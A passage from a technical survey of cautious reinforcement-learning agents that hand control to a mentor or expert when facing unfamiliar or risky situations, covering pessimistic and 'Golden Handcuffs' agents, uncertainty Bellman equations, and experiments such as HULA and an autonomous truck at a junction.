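Suppose $\beta = 0.95$ and four world models have probabilities of 70, 20, 8 and 2 per cent. The agent keeps the first three and ignores the last. Going through a door is worth 0.9 in two of the three worlds and 0 in the other, so it scores 0. Standing still is worth 0.3 in all three, so it scores 0.3. The agent therefore stands still, although the door is better on average. A higher $\beta$ makes the agent guard against less probable worlds.

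An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it what is possible. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random from its current beliefs. It computes the value $X$ that this mentor would achieve in this world, and compares it with $Y$, the worst-case score of its own best plan. It hands over if either

- $X > Y + Z$, where $Z$ is a random positive number, or
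- $Y = 0$.

The comparison with $X$ is for finding opportunities, since it makes the agent ask when the mentor might do much better. The test $Y = 0$, which Cohen and Hutter call the "zero condition", is the safety trigger. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the condition means that every plan is worthless in at least one plausible world. Cohen and Hutter assume that rewards in the true world never fall below some small positive number, and they prove that the zero condition then occurs only finitely often.

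They also prove that, with probability 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking goes to zero. Both results require the true world and the mentor's real policy to be among the agent's hypotheses, and neither gives a rate of convergence. The first result, like asymptotic optimality, can hold for an agent in a trap, so showing that the agent avoids traps requires a separate argument.

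### Events without precedent

The argument concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as an action with a catastrophic result. Consistent with all experience so far is a copy of the true world that is identical until $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero. Until then, the copy and the true world make the same predictions, so no amount of experience can make the copy less probable relative to the true world.

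If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the copy is among the worlds that the agent keeps. Any plan that causes $E$ at the next step then scores 0. The agent either prefers another plan with a positive score or, if there is none, hands over. The chance that the agent itself is ever the first to cause $E$ satisfies

$$P(\text{agent causes } E \text{ first}) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the probability that the agent gives the copy at the start. If this is one in a million, guaranteeing a chance of at most 1 per cent requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts with more of its belief on the true world.

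The designer doesn't need to define $E$ or think of it in advance. But the list of world models must contain a doomed copy for every event the agent should avoid. Without these copies, an agent whose list contained the true world could learn to predict well and still have no reason for caution. Cohen and Hutter supply the copies by including every world model that a program can compute within given limits on time and memory. The guarantee then covers events that a program can detect within related limits.

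Under a similar condition, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take. It can still behave differently from the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. Because the mentor takes both actions, the agent can favor the better one, and whatever the value of $\beta$, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

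### The Golden Handcuffs agent

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) replace the worst case with an average over all hypotheses. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but they make the agent cautious by letting its hypotheses include rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and, under its hypotheses, might lose a great deal.

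Ebtekar and Cohen scale values by $1-\gamma$, so a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. Let $V^*$ be the expected value of the agent's best plan, averaged over its hypotheses. At each step $t$, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. If a mentor is partway through a turn of several steps, the mentor chooses the action and the agent skips to step 5.
2. Otherwise the agent computes $V^*$. If $V^* \le -1$, it hands over to any mentor for one step.
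3. With probability $\eta(t)$, whatever the result of step 2, the agent picks a mentor at random and hands over for $H(t)$ steps.
4. If neither rule has led to a handover, the agent takes the first action of its best plan.
5. The environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent adds them to its history.

Step 2 is the anticipatory trigger. Because real rewards are never negative, only imagined losses can bring $V^*$ down to $-1$. The trigger therefore responds to losses that the agent can't rule out. An agent that was certain of getting 0 forever under every plan would have $V^* = 0$ and would carry on alone.

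The random turns in step 3 let the agent learn strategies it would never risk trying itself. Ebtekar and Cohen set $\eta(t) = t^{-1/3}$ and $H(t) = \ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$, so these turns become rarer and longer, and the share of steps they take up falls slowly to zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, around the millionth step, a turn has a 1 per cent chance of starting and lasts about 230 steps, so a mentor is in control roughly 70 per cent of the time. Around the trillionth step, the share is about 4 per cent.

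### How far ahead the trigger reacts

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that under the agent's best plan, there is a probability $p$ that every reward from $k$ steps ahead onwards is $-L$. All other rewards are 1. The value of this plan is

$$V^* = (1-p) + p\left[(1-\gamma^k) - \gamma^k L\right] = 1 - p\,\gamma^k (L+1)$$

The agent hands over when this is at most $-1$, which means

$$p\,\gamma^k \ge \frac{2}{L+1}$$

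With $L = 99$, the right-hand side is 0.02. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.2$, the agent reacts to a possible disaster up to about 229 steps ahead. The table gives the furthest distance for other values, keeping $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Chance of disaster $p$ | $L = 99$ | $L = 999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 229 steps | 458 steps |
| 0.05 | 91 steps | 320 steps |
| 0.01 | never | 160 steps |

Raising $L$ from 99 to 999 adds 229 steps to the distance wherever the trigger already fires. The discount factor $\gamma$ matters more. With $L = 99$ and $p = 0.2$, the distance is 21 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ but about 2,300 for $\gamma = 0.999$.

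### When a safe alternative exists

$V^*$ is the value of the best plan, so the trigger doesn't fire as long as the agent knows of one acceptable course of action. In the side-exit version of the corridor, the unknown cells beyond the door don't fire the trigger, because the agent can leave by the exit.

An agent that computes $V^*$ exactly also takes the safe alternative, because it follows the plan that keeps the trigger from firing. In the basic corridor, it can turn round or stand still at cell 3 without calling anyone. It does the same in the harmless version, where cell 6 is the goal. It raises no false alarm there, but it doesn't reach the goal unless a mentor leads it through during a random turn. Comparing triggers by their false alarms would miss this failure.

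Discounting can also make the agent give up its alternative too early. Suppose that $L = 99$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.2$ as before, and that a safe alternative gives a reward of 0.5 at every step but is available only until the agent passes a one-way door. If the possible disaster lies 300 steps beyond the door, going through is worth about 0.02, so the agent takes the alternative. If it lies 400 steps beyond, going through is worth 0.64, so the agent goes through. The trigger then fires 171 steps past the door, when the disaster is still 229 steps away but nobody can go back. The lead time is minus 171 steps, because it is measured to the door, where the agent could last take the alternative.

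### What the agent's regret leaves out

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. For any small $\varepsilon > 0$, there may still be steps at which some mentor with a non-negligible chance of selection would do better than the agent by at least $\varepsilon$. The expected number of such steps among the first $T$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$, so their expected share of all steps goes to zero.

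The exponent does not get worse with the number of dimensions, unlike the one for novelty-based querying, but the constants are large. The full theorem bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls, and one of its terms is

$$4\,T^{2/3}\left(\frac{L+2}{q}\right)^2 \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

Here $w_\mu$ is the prior probability of the true world, and $q$ is the smallest selection probability among the mentors being compared. With a single mentor, $L = 99$ and $w_\mu = 1/1000$, this term alone exceeds the largest possible sum until $T$ reaches about $2 \times 10^{16}$ steps.

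The definition of regret is also weaker than Plaut and colleagues' definition, because it compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's position. It therefore leaves out most of the loss from walking into a trap, which the safety theorem has to rule out.

A further theorem limits how often the safety trigger fires. The expected number of steps with $V^* \le -1$, over an unlimited run, is at most

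$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

With the same numbers and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is about 68,000. It covers both necessary and needless handovers, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The limit also loosens as the agent looks further ahead, growing tenfold when $\gamma$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999.

Without discounting, there might be no useful limit. An agent that considers every computable world can gain confidence in a claim such as "no future reward will be negative" more slowly than any computable function. For claims about the near future, there is a limit. The probabilities the agent assigns to a negative or missing reward exactly $s$ steps ahead, added up over the whole run, have an expected total of at most $s \ln(1/w_\mu)$. Discounting places most of the value in the near future, so the agent can regain its confidence.

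### What counts as a simple event

For the safety theorem, Ebtekar and Cohen let the agent consider every world that a computer program can generate, with more weight on shorter programs. An event is *low-complexity* if a short program can read the history, including the action just chosen, and decide whether the event has occurred. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If

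$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a constant $C$ that does not depend on the event, then the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does.

The proof resembles the one with the doomed copies. The agent's hypotheses include programs that match all its experience so far but give $-L$ forever once $E$ occurs. If the event is simpler, these programs can be shorter and so have more weight. Once their combined probability reaches $2/(L+1)$, the value is at most $-1$. This threshold is the one from the worked example with $k = 0$, because the imagined loss begins at once.

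So although the trigger depends on the whole future, this guarantee covers only events that the next action would bring about. That can be enough to avoid a distant danger. If "the agent has gone through the door" is a simple enough event, a mentor must go through first, no matter how far away the disaster is.

Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the required $L$. With $L = 99$, as in the worked example, the theorem covers only events for which $K(E) + C$ is at most 6.6 bits. At 30 bits, $L$ has to be about a billion, and the limit on safety handovers rises from 68,000 to over 700 billion. A program that recognises an injured person in camera images would need far more than 30 bits. An agent with a smaller $L$ may also avoid such events, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

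A simple event isn't necessarily dangerous. "This is step one million" is very simple, and every action at that step brings it about. If $L$ is large enough for the theorem to cover this event, a mentor must act at that step even if nothing else has changed. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. The agent may be unable to reach a result simply because it would require performance beyond all its mentors.

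Protection against an event weakens as the event becomes common. The agent can cause its $n$th occurrence only if

$$n \log_2^2(n+1) > L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

If $L$ is a thousand times the minimum for a first occurrence, mentors must cause the first 36 occurrences. This is useful when the event is harmless, because the agent gradually learns to accept it. But if a mentor keeps making the same mistake, the agent eventually becomes free to make it too.

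### What the mentor must be able to do

A mentor for either agent only has to know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one. Many catastrophes may be hard to recognise in advance but easy to avoid by behaving normally. But the guarantees offer little protection if the mentor is unsafe. When the Golden Handcuffs agent hands over at random, the mentor acts for hundreds of steps without any check on $V^*$.

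The mentor also has to cope with situations it would not have created. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the results of what the agent and the other mentors did, and that whether mentors can stay safe under these conditions needs study. The trigger does not test whether the mentor can still rescue the situation. In one case Ebtekar and Cohen describe, the agent has built a successor without the safety trigger, and a mentor that takes control of the original agent may have no power over the successor.

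### Replacing the ideal predictor

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, because $V^*$ averages over all programs. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their own agent, but it works through every possible history up to its planning horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with two actions, one observation and two possible rewards, there are about $10^{276}$ such histories.

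A practical agent would have to use a learned world model. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, asks whether it would still hand over at the right moments. Let $b$ limit how far the learned model's probability for any event can differ from the ideal model's, under any plan the agent considers. If the agent plans perfectly with the learned model, its estimate of the best value can be wrong by up to $(L+1)b$. To be sure of never missing a handover that the ideal agent would make, the agent has to raise its threshold by that amount:

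$$\text{hand over if } \hat{V} \le -1 + (L+1)\,b$$

With $L = 99$ and $b = 0.01$, the threshold rises from $-1$ to 0. With $b = 0.02$, it rises to 1, the highest possible value, so the agent always hands over. A larger $L$ gives stronger protection in the safety theorem, but leaves less room for error in the model. At $L = 10^9$, an error of two parts in a billion is enough to make the cautious rule useless.

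The model is also likely to be least accurate where the trigger matters most. Suwandi shows that if a history has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in training, the model's error after it can be up to 10,000 times the average training error. The limit on $b$ grows with the square root of the error, so it can be 100 times larger. For a history that never occurred in training, the average sets no limit on the error. These are worst cases, and a model that generalises well may do much better.

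Errors in the model can keep the trigger from firing as well as set it off. In another of Suwandi's examples, an agent chooses a sequence of binary actions. The model correctly gives every sequence a 50 per cent chance of success except one, which it gives 75 per cent when the true chance is 25 per cent. With 20 actions, random training data contain the misjudged sequence about once in a million runs, so the average error is tiny, but the planner chooses that sequence every time. $V^*$ is also a maximum over plans, so one overrated plan can keep it above the threshold.

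Even a correct handover decision does not ensure that the learned agent takes the safe alternative. Suwandi illustrates this with two equally likely worlds and two actions. The first action earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, and the second does the reverse, so both average 0.5. The ideal agent breaks the tie by choosing the first action, but a learned agent that slightly overrates the second action chooses the second. At a threshold of 0, neither agent hands over, yet in one of the two worlds the ideal agent always earns 1 and the learned agent always earns 0.

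The example relies on a tie, and the results are reversed in the other world, so the learned agent is no worse on average. As Suwandi points out, the example also doesn't contradict the theorem for the ideal agent. But it does show that one must test what a learned agent does between handovers, as well as whether it hands over at the right times.

### Working systems

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, applied a similar idea in an early, small-scale system. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards from the same data. In its most cautious setting, their method repeatedly draws 20 of these networks and improves the policy against whichever one predicts the worst result. The networks' predictions are similar on familiar inputs but may differ on new ones, so an action with a small, certain reward becomes attractive in a new situation.

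The first task was to label handwritten digits. A correct label earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and asking for help always earned 0.25. When the agent worked out its policy for each image separately, the most cautious version asked for help on 2 per cent of new digits, 89 per cent of pictures of clothing and 68 per cent of letters. Many of the letters it labelled without asking looked like digits. When it had to find one policy for a whole set of images, it asked on only 29 per cent of the clothing and 6 per cent of the letters, because averaging over many images hid the worst case for each one.

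In another version, a signal showed whether help was available, and the value of asking depended on it. When help was available, the cautious agents asked for it on unfamiliar clothing much more often than the others did. When it was not, they never asked, and chose labels that carried a smaller penalty if wrong.

Only one task, a simple driving game, required planning over many steps. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, but afterwards they also appeared on the road. The more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the others almost always drove at full speed. The cautious agents learned to slow down without anyone labelling slow driving as safe. But the method assumed that the agent knew exactly how its actions would move the car and was uncertain only about rewards. Caution also depended on having enough data. In a version of the digit task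 with noisy rewards, agents trained on 1 per cent of the images did not become more cautious in the robust settings, apparently because they had not learned that asking for help reliably earned a small reward.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, deal with uncertainty about what actions will do. Their agent, SOOPER, has a conservative fallback policy, which fills the mentor's role. Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come. The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy. If the total reaches a set budget $d$, the fallback policy takes over:

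$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) \ge d$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $Q$ is the pessimistic estimate, which is higher where the world model is uncertain.

The Golden Handcuffs agent checks whether any good plan remains, whereas SOOPER checks whether the fallback policy that would take over could still cope after the proposed action. In the basic corridor, even the fallback policy can't turn back after going through the door. If SOOPER gave the unknown cells a high enough cost, it would therefore reject that step and hand over control at cell 3, where the fallback policy can still walk away.

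Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent stays within its cost budget with high probability while it learns, and that its performance approaches the best that the budget allows. The proof assumes a safe fallback policy, a world model with correct uncertainty estimates, and reasonably smooth dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout tests on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those in training. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER earned roughly twice the fallback policy's reward and stayed within the budget.

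The race car is a more realistic test than the digit and driving tasks, but SOOPER's guarantee only keeps the expected total cost of an episode within the budget, which can still allow a rare disaster. The agent also resets after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning from a single run without resets as an open problem. Plaut and colleagues proved their guarantee for that setting, with an agent that does not forecast.

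## Carrying uncertainty about future states back to the present decision

SOOPER's pessimistic estimate combines predicted costs with uncertainty about the world model. A simpler anticipatory trigger uses only the uncertainty. It applies a reactive trigger's novelty score to the states the agent's plan leads to, then combines the results into one number for the present state. The designer doesn't have to define a disaster or list hypotheses about the world. The agent only has to score individual states and know, or learn, which states follow which.

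### From one state to a plan

Reinforcement learners already do this kind of sum for rewards. By the *Bellman equation*, the value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value that the agent can expect from the next state. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, wrote a similar equation for uncertainty. In its discounted form it is

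$$U(s) = \nu(s) + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[U(s')\right]$$

Here $\nu(s)$ is the *local uncertainty*, which concerns the state $s$ alone, and $s'$ is the next state. The expectation averages over the actions the agent's policy might choose and the states they might lead to.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compute $\nu$ from the agent's beliefs about rewards and transitions. They prove that $U$ is then at least as large as the variance of the agent's beliefs about how good its policy is. The proof assumes that runs have limited length, rewards are bounded, and the agent never visits a state twice in one run. In a simple case, $\nu$ is at most a constant divided by the number of earlier visits, so this upper limit is a hundred times smaller after a hundred visits than after one. A designer can use the recursion with some other novelty score as $\nu$, but the proof then no longer applies.

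The equation was designed for exploration. An exploring agent seeks out high values of $U$ because it has most to learn there, and this strategy beat a standard one on 51 of 57 Atari games. A cautious agent would stop at the same values. The Atari results are evidence that the recursion can guide an agent's behaviour, but they don't test whether it works as an alarm.

The discount factor appears squared because $U$ is a variance. A reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ of its size, and scaling a quantity by $\gamma^k$ scales its variance by $\gamma^{2k}$, as *Mind Dreamer* (2026) derives. The trigger therefore discounts distant states more heavily than the agent's value function does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, uncertainty twenty steps away counts for 1.5 per cent of its size, against 12 per cent for a reward at the same distance.

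Adding variances also keeps long plans from looking worse merely because they are long. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare one uncertain reward with a chain of $H$ smaller ones that have the same total variance. Adding standard deviations instead would overstate the chain's uncertainty by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, or about 3.2 for ten steps. But variances can simply be added only if the uncertainties are independent. Suppose two successive states each have a variance of 1, and their uncertainties are perfectly correlated because fog makes both states unfamiliar. With a discount factor of 0.9, the variance of their discounted sum is $(1+0.9)^2 = 3.61$, about twice the 1.81 that the recursion gives.

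### The corridor in numbers

In the basic corridor, let $\nu = 1$ in the unfamiliar cells 5 and 6 and 0 elsewhere, and let the agent plan to walk forward all the way. Nothing follows cell 6, so $U(6) = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\gamma^2$ is 0.81, and working backwards gives

- $U(5) = 1 + 0.81 \times 1 = 1.81$
- $U(4) = 0 + 0.81 \times 1.81 = 1.47$
- $U(3) = 0 + 0.81 \times 1.47 = 1.19$
- $U(2) = 0 + 0.81 \times 1.19 = 0.96$

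With a threshold of 1, the alarm goes off at cell 3, just before the one-way door. The table shows how much the alarm's location depends on $\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.64 | Cell 4, too late |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.81 | Cell 3, just in time |
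| 0.99 | 1.79 | 1.83 | 1.86 | 1.90 | 1.94 | 1.98 | Cell 0, three steps early |

Lowering the threshold would fix the case of $\gamma = 0.8$, since any value between 0.43 and 0.67 triggers the alarm at cell 3. This would not have worked with novelty alone, which was the same in cells 0 to 4. However, a lower threshold also makes the agent stop for milder novelty elsewhere.

A harder problem is that the recursion does not include the door. The alarm depends only on the distance to the unfamiliar cells, which in this corridor happen to begin two steps beyond cell 3. If they began twenty steps beyond it, cell 3 would score 0.03 with $\gamma = 0.9$. The alarm would still come two steps before the unfamiliar cells, but the agent would already be 18 steps past the point of no return.

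### Average, best case and single action

Suppose the agent's policy at cell 3 in the side-exit version takes the exit half the time and the door the other half. The recursion can score each action separately by assuming the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the exit scores 0 and the door scores 1.19. There are three ways to use these scores.

| Reading at cell 3 | Score | Threshold of 1 | Question it answers |
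|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the policy's actions | 0.59 | Silent | How much unfamiliar territory lies ahead on average if the agent carries on alone? |
| Minimum over actions | 0 | Silent | Can the agent still stay on familiar ground? |
| Score of "go through the door" | 1.19 | Alarm | Should this particular step go ahead? |

The average is useful for a decision made before any action, such as whether to send a robot on an errand. It is a poor guide at the door, because the agent either goes through or doesn't. If the policy chose the door one time in ten, the average would fall to 0.12, but one run in ten would still end behind the door.

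The minimum, like the value $V^*$ of the Golden Handcuffs agent, depends on the best available course of action, so it protects an agent only if the agent then takes that course. Checking the minimum doesn't help an agent that finds it to be 0 and walks through the door anyway.

To stop the fatal step, the agent has to score the action it is about to take. The lowest score among the available actions then helps it decide how to respond. If the door scores high and the exit scores low, the agent can refuse the door and leave by the exit without calling anyone. If every action scores high, refusing one won't help, and the agent should hand over.

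Even this combination can go wrong, because the scores assume that the agent returns to its old policy after one step. In the basic corridor, going back from cell 3 scores 0.78, since the policy would then walk forward again. Going back lowers the score only because it delays the danger. An agent that replaces a refused step with the lowest-scoring one therefore goes back to cell 2. Walking forward from there scores 0.96, which is under the threshold, so the agent returns to cell 3 and repeats the cycle. If the recursion instead assumed the best action at every later step, going back would score 0.

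### Learning the score from data

These calculations assume a known map. An agent that learns $U$ from recorded experience has no record of the steps it has never taken, which are the steps that should make it stop or ask for help.

In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a chain of states much like the corridor. All the data come from a policy that always takes action *a*, but the agent must evaluate a policy that switches to the untried action *b* further on. At an early state, a novelty score is low because the data cover that state and action *a*, but uncertainty about the policy's value should be high because the data cannot show what happens after the switch. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for exploring agents, which must consider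 their uncertainty about the states an action leads to as well as about the action itself.

Zanger and colleagues tested whether an agent can detect this kind of gap before starting a task. Their agent moves through a grid with four coloured doors and is rewarded for opening the door of a specified colour. Its training data came from a policy that was expert when the target door was on the south or west wall, but followed a fixed random network when the door was on the north or east wall. The data contained most combinations of grid and task, so a task from the badly covered half did not look new. In the starting state, the agent had to reject four of six tasks and then attempt one of the remaining two. Every method except random rejection rejected the tasks with the highest uncertainty.

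| Method for rejecting tasks | Return, grid size 5 | Return, grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Novelty carried back through a learned recursion | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| The same, with a correction for untried actions | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Disagreement among 3 value networks | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Disagreement among 35 value networks | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Zanger and colleagues' method | 10.54 | 6.72 |

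The plain recursion did worse than chance. Zanger and colleagues explain that it adds novelty only for steps in the data, so it never adds any for an untried action. The correction adds the action's own novelty whenever the network makes a prediction, whether or not the data contain that action.

The same thing can happen in the corridor. If the agent's records end at cell 4, its network may give the step to cell 5 a score of 0, because training doesn't prevent it, and then every earlier cell scores 0 too. With the correction, the untried step scores 1 and cell 3 scores 0.81. This is less than the 1.19 computed with the full map, because without the map the agent can't count the second unfamiliar cell. It is also below the threshold of 1, so the agent would not stop or ask for help at the door.

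Zanger and colleagues' own method avoids a separate novelty score. It starts with a fixed network $g$ that has random outputs, and invents rewards for which $g$ is the correct value function:

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a')$$

A second network learns values from these rewards. It can recover $g$ only where the data cover what the policy will do later, so the remaining gap between the two networks measures uncertainty about the policy's future. Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared gap equals the variance among many separately trained value networks.

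The experiment is good evidence that an agent can detect, from the starting state, a distant gap in its data. It is weaker evidence that an agent can judge when to raise an alarm, since the agent always had to reject exactly four tasks and never had to decide whether any task was risky enough to refuse. The agent also lost only some reward for opening the wrong door.

An example in *Leave It Better Than Found* (2026) shows how accounting for uncertainty about future states can help within a task. One robot has to leave an object where a second robot can collect it. The second robot can't pick anything up in the centre of the warehouse and never trained with objects there, but the value function badly overestimates a drop point in that area. The first robot leaves the object in the centre if it relies on the value function alone, but chooses the next-best place, where its uncertainty is low,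 if it also accounts for uncertainty. The robots don't need a mentor because a familiar alternative exists.

Learned scores can also be too high. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, show that earlier versions of the recursion count some of the world's randomness as ignorance. In their small example, the tightest earlier version gives the starting state a score of 21.3, while the true variance of the agent's beliefs is 15.7. They derive a recursion that gives the exact figure by subtracting the average effect of chance. The two versions agree if the world and the policy are both deterministic. In a random world, the older version would cause extra false alarms at any threshold between the two figures. The exact result assumes that experience in one state gives no information about others, which is rarely true of a neural network.

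### Asking for help when the outcome varies

Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, use a different quantity in their method, HULA. It estimates how much the agent's total reward, or *return*, would vary if the agent carried on alone from its present state many times. During training, the agent learns the average return $Q$ as usual, along with the average squared return $M$:

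$$M(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r^2 + 2\gamma\, r\, Q(s',a') + \gamma^2 M(s',a')\right]$$

The paper omits the factor $r$ from the middle term, but squaring the return produces it. The variance of the return is $M - Q^2$. After training, HULA works as follows at each step.

1. The agent computes the variance $v_t$ of the return from its present state.
2. If $v_t \ge \epsilon$, it takes the action that the expert provides.
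3. Otherwise it takes the action that its own policy prefers.

The paper's introduction says the agent asks when the variance falls below the threshold, but the algorithm and experiments use the rule given here. The agent never calls the expert during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method in which the agent asks when its epistemic uncertainty is high. In a grid world and the video game Pong, this method did better than asking in random states, but it needs the expert during training.

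Singi and colleagues tested HULA on three grid maps. On two of them, the agent knows exactly where it is, but the floor is slippery, so the agent moves as intended 45 per cent of the time and otherwise in a random direction. Stepping into a trap ends the run. The expert's moves never slip. On the third map, the agent sees only the five-by-five patch of cells around it, so different places can look identical, while the expert sees everything.

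They varied the threshold to get different numbers of calls and compared HULA with an agent that had learned when to call through a penalty for each call in training. On the slippery maps, each agent trained this way made about 70,000 calls to the expert while learning. When the two methods then made equal numbers of calls, they did about equally well on a map with traps. On the map with limited vision, HULA did better with budgets of more than two and up to eight calls, and about as well with larger budgets.

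On the remaining map, which has a dangerous shortcut, the agent trained with the expert earned more. It had learned to walk towards the shortcut because help was available during training. HULA's agent had learned to act alone, so it took the long way round and rarely reached the states where help would have been most valuable. However, HULA's agent was more flexible with small budgets. Singi and colleagues could not find a penalty that made the agent trained with the expert finish the task with two calls for help.

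HULA saves a great deal of the expert's time in training. However, the comparison included no agent that asked for help at random or in response to novelty, so it doesn't show whether variance of return is a better trigger than novelty.

### Why a familiar situation can have a varied outcome

On the slippery maps, the agent could know every probability exactly and still not know whether its next step would land in a trap. The variance of the return has two parts:

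$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \text{world})\right]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{world}]\right)}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

Here "world" means a full description of how the environment works. If the agent knows the world, the ignorance term is 0, but the chance term may still be large. The uncertainty Bellman equation is meant to measure only the ignorance term. HULA learns one estimate of $Q$ and one of $M$, so it has no separate measure of how wrong those estimates might be. In a state unlike any in its training, both estimates could be wrong in a way that gives a low variance.

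Asking about chance still made sense in these experiments, because the expert did not slip and could tell identical-looking places apart.

Variance is also a poor measure of danger when failure is likely. If success earns 1 and failure 0, and the agent fails with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. This peaks at $p = 0.5$ and is the same for a 10 per cent chance of failure as for a 90 per cent chance. With a variance threshold of 0.16, the agent asks for help only when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that is certain to fall from the narrow ledge has a variance of 0 and doesn't ask, even if a mentor could save it. A trigger based on $p$ itself, the learned probability of failure, avoids this problem.

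Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, measured chance and ignorance separately for a simulated truck crossing a busy junction. A network predicts the distribution of returns that an action might bring, and the variance of that distribution measures chance. Several networks also predict the average return, and the variance among their predictions measures ignorance. If the relevant variance for the chosen action is too high, the truck stops before the junction, provided it still can.

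In one familiar traffic scene, a car had slowed down behind another that was turning off. The agent expected the car behind to turn too and rated "go" as the best action, but the predicted returns for "go" had a variance of 12 because that car might drive straight on. The agent could not have learned this driver's intention from more training on such scenes, but stopping avoided the collision.

Over 1,000 test runs in familiar traffic, a version that measured only the uncertainty due to chance collided in 1.7 per cent of runs and took 33 seconds on average to cross when Hoel and colleagues set no limit on the standard deviation of the return. With a limit of 2, collisions fell to 0.2 per cent and the average crossing took 39 seconds. With a limit of 1, there were no collisions, but the average crossing took 61 seconds.

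In a test of how the truck handled ignorance, other cars could drive at up to 25 metres per second, though none had exceeded 15 in training. Collisions rose sharply without a limit on disagreement and fell almost to zero with a strict one. But with the strict limit, more runs timed out because the truck had waited too long. Some of those waits were probably false alarms, though the number of timeouts doesn't show how many.

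### Advice for a driver that is still learning

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures to decide when a learning agent should ask an expert for advice. The agent controls the speed of a simulated car at junctions without traffic lights, using a camera and a laser scanner. The expert, available only during training, is a rule-based driving program that knows the positions of all vehicles.

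The agent asks if either of two scores exceeds a high percentile of its own recent values:

- **Ignorance:** how much several prediction heads in the network disagree about the returns, averaged over all the actions the agent could take.
- **Chance:** how widely the worse outcomes of the chosen action vary.

Abouelazm and colleagues tried two measures of disagreement. One compares the heads' entire predicted distributions of returns. The other compares only their averages over the worst outcomes, and it gave somewhat better results. The researchers average disagreement over actions because this makes the estimate more stable and because they regard ignorance as a property of the state. This averaging has the same weakness for a safety trigger as it did at the corridor's door. If the heads disagree strongly about one of five actions and agree about the rest, the score is a fifth of the disagreement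 about that action, even if the car is about to take that action.

The percentile rule also makes the trigger relative to the agent's recent experience. An agent whose recent experience was all safe still asks when it is least certain, while one that has been in difficulty for a while may treat high uncertainty as normal and not ask.

Once the agent asked for advice, it followed the expert for a set number of steps and then could not ask again for a while. The table gives the car's success rates on junctions it had not seen in training, when advice had been available for half of the training steps.

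| Training | Heavy traffic | Heaviest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| One step of advice, then a one-step pause | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Five steps of advice, then a five-step pause | 73.5% | 60.7% |

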